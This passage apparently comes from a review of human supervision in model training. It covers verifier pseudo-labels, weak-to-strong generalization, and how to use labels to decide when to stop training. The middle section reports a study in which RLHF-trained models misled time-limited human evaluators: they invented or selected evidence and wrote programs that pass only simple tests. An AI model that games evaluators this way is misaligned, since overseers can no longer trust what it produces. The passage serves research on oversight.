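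Human correction had a much wider effect here than in the label-buying trials, because each grade helped train a checker that could be used on any number of new proofs. But the main experiments don't include a run without the expert grades, so they don't show how much those grades contributed. The automatic labels are also pseudo-labels. If each analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw, at least one of 64 independent analyses will almost certainly find it. But if the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, all 64 will miss it, and the procedure will label the proof correct. Regular expert review of proofs that passed would be the natural way to look for these unanimous errors in the checker.

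### When the person is wrong

People also make mistakes as teachers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) studied an early version of this problem, with a weak model standing in for the human. Stronger models fine-tuned on the weak model's labels usually outperformed it. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This result required an added loss term that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident predictions when the teacher disagreed. This is a form of self-labelling, so it should help only if the student's confident disagreements are mostly right.

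*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration. With too much training, the student starts to fit the teacher's mistakes. For one kind of loss, and under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount of their disagreement. It is therefore realistic to expect the student to tolerate some human error, particularly scattered mistakes. Consistent errors are more dangerous because the student can learn them as a pattern.

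A weak model may not make the same mistakes as a person, though. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human evaluators. One group had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, choosing between two options. The other had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The researchers compared the evaluators' judgements before and after the model was trained by reinforcement learning on rewards based on, or designed to imitate, human judgement.

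Training made people approve the models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 points, but barely improved correctness. On the passage questions, with a reward model trained for that task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence, and wrote programs that failed in general but passed the simple tests people tend to try.

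The models had 7 billion parameters and the evaluators had little time, so the exact rates don't apply to careful experts. But they show how much the budget example depends on accurate checking. If 400 of the 500 labels selected for checking are wrong, and the checkers accept 65% of those, they fix only 140, fewer than a perfect checker would fix among 500 labels chosen at random.

Rewarding approval created the pressure to mislead. Neither majority-vote training nor training on stored answers has an evaluator to persuade, but the pressure could appear if people's verdicts on the model's solutions became the reward. Annotators who solve the problem before seeing the model's answer would be much harder to mislead, but solving it first takes longer and is impossible when the problem is too hard for them.

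Yang and colleagues note in their survey of human supervision that evaluators may need a model's help when tasks approach or exceed the limits of expert ability. The DeepSeek team's experts had such help when they reviewed flaws found by the verifier. This help makes some errors easier to see, but it also makes the experts' judgement depend on the verifier's, so they may miss flaws that the verifier misses.

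### Deciding when to stop

People can also use their labels to decide when to stop training, which takes much less work than correcting the training data. Shafayat and colleagues needed only about 170 labelled problems to find a good stopping point. A random sample of 500 problems would measure accuracy with a standard error of about two points, so a ten-point fall between checkpoints would be obvious.

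Labels for monitoring have to come from a random sample that the model doesn't train on. Labels collected with CARE can't serve as a test, because CARE picks questions on which the vote seems to be wrong. Developers with a budget of 500 checks therefore have to divide it between training and monitoring, and there is a good case for setting aside the monitoring labels first, because without them nobody can tell whether the corrections are working.

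Stopping training doesn't correct any labels, so training will probably go wrong again if it resumes from the best checkpoint with the same kind of votes.
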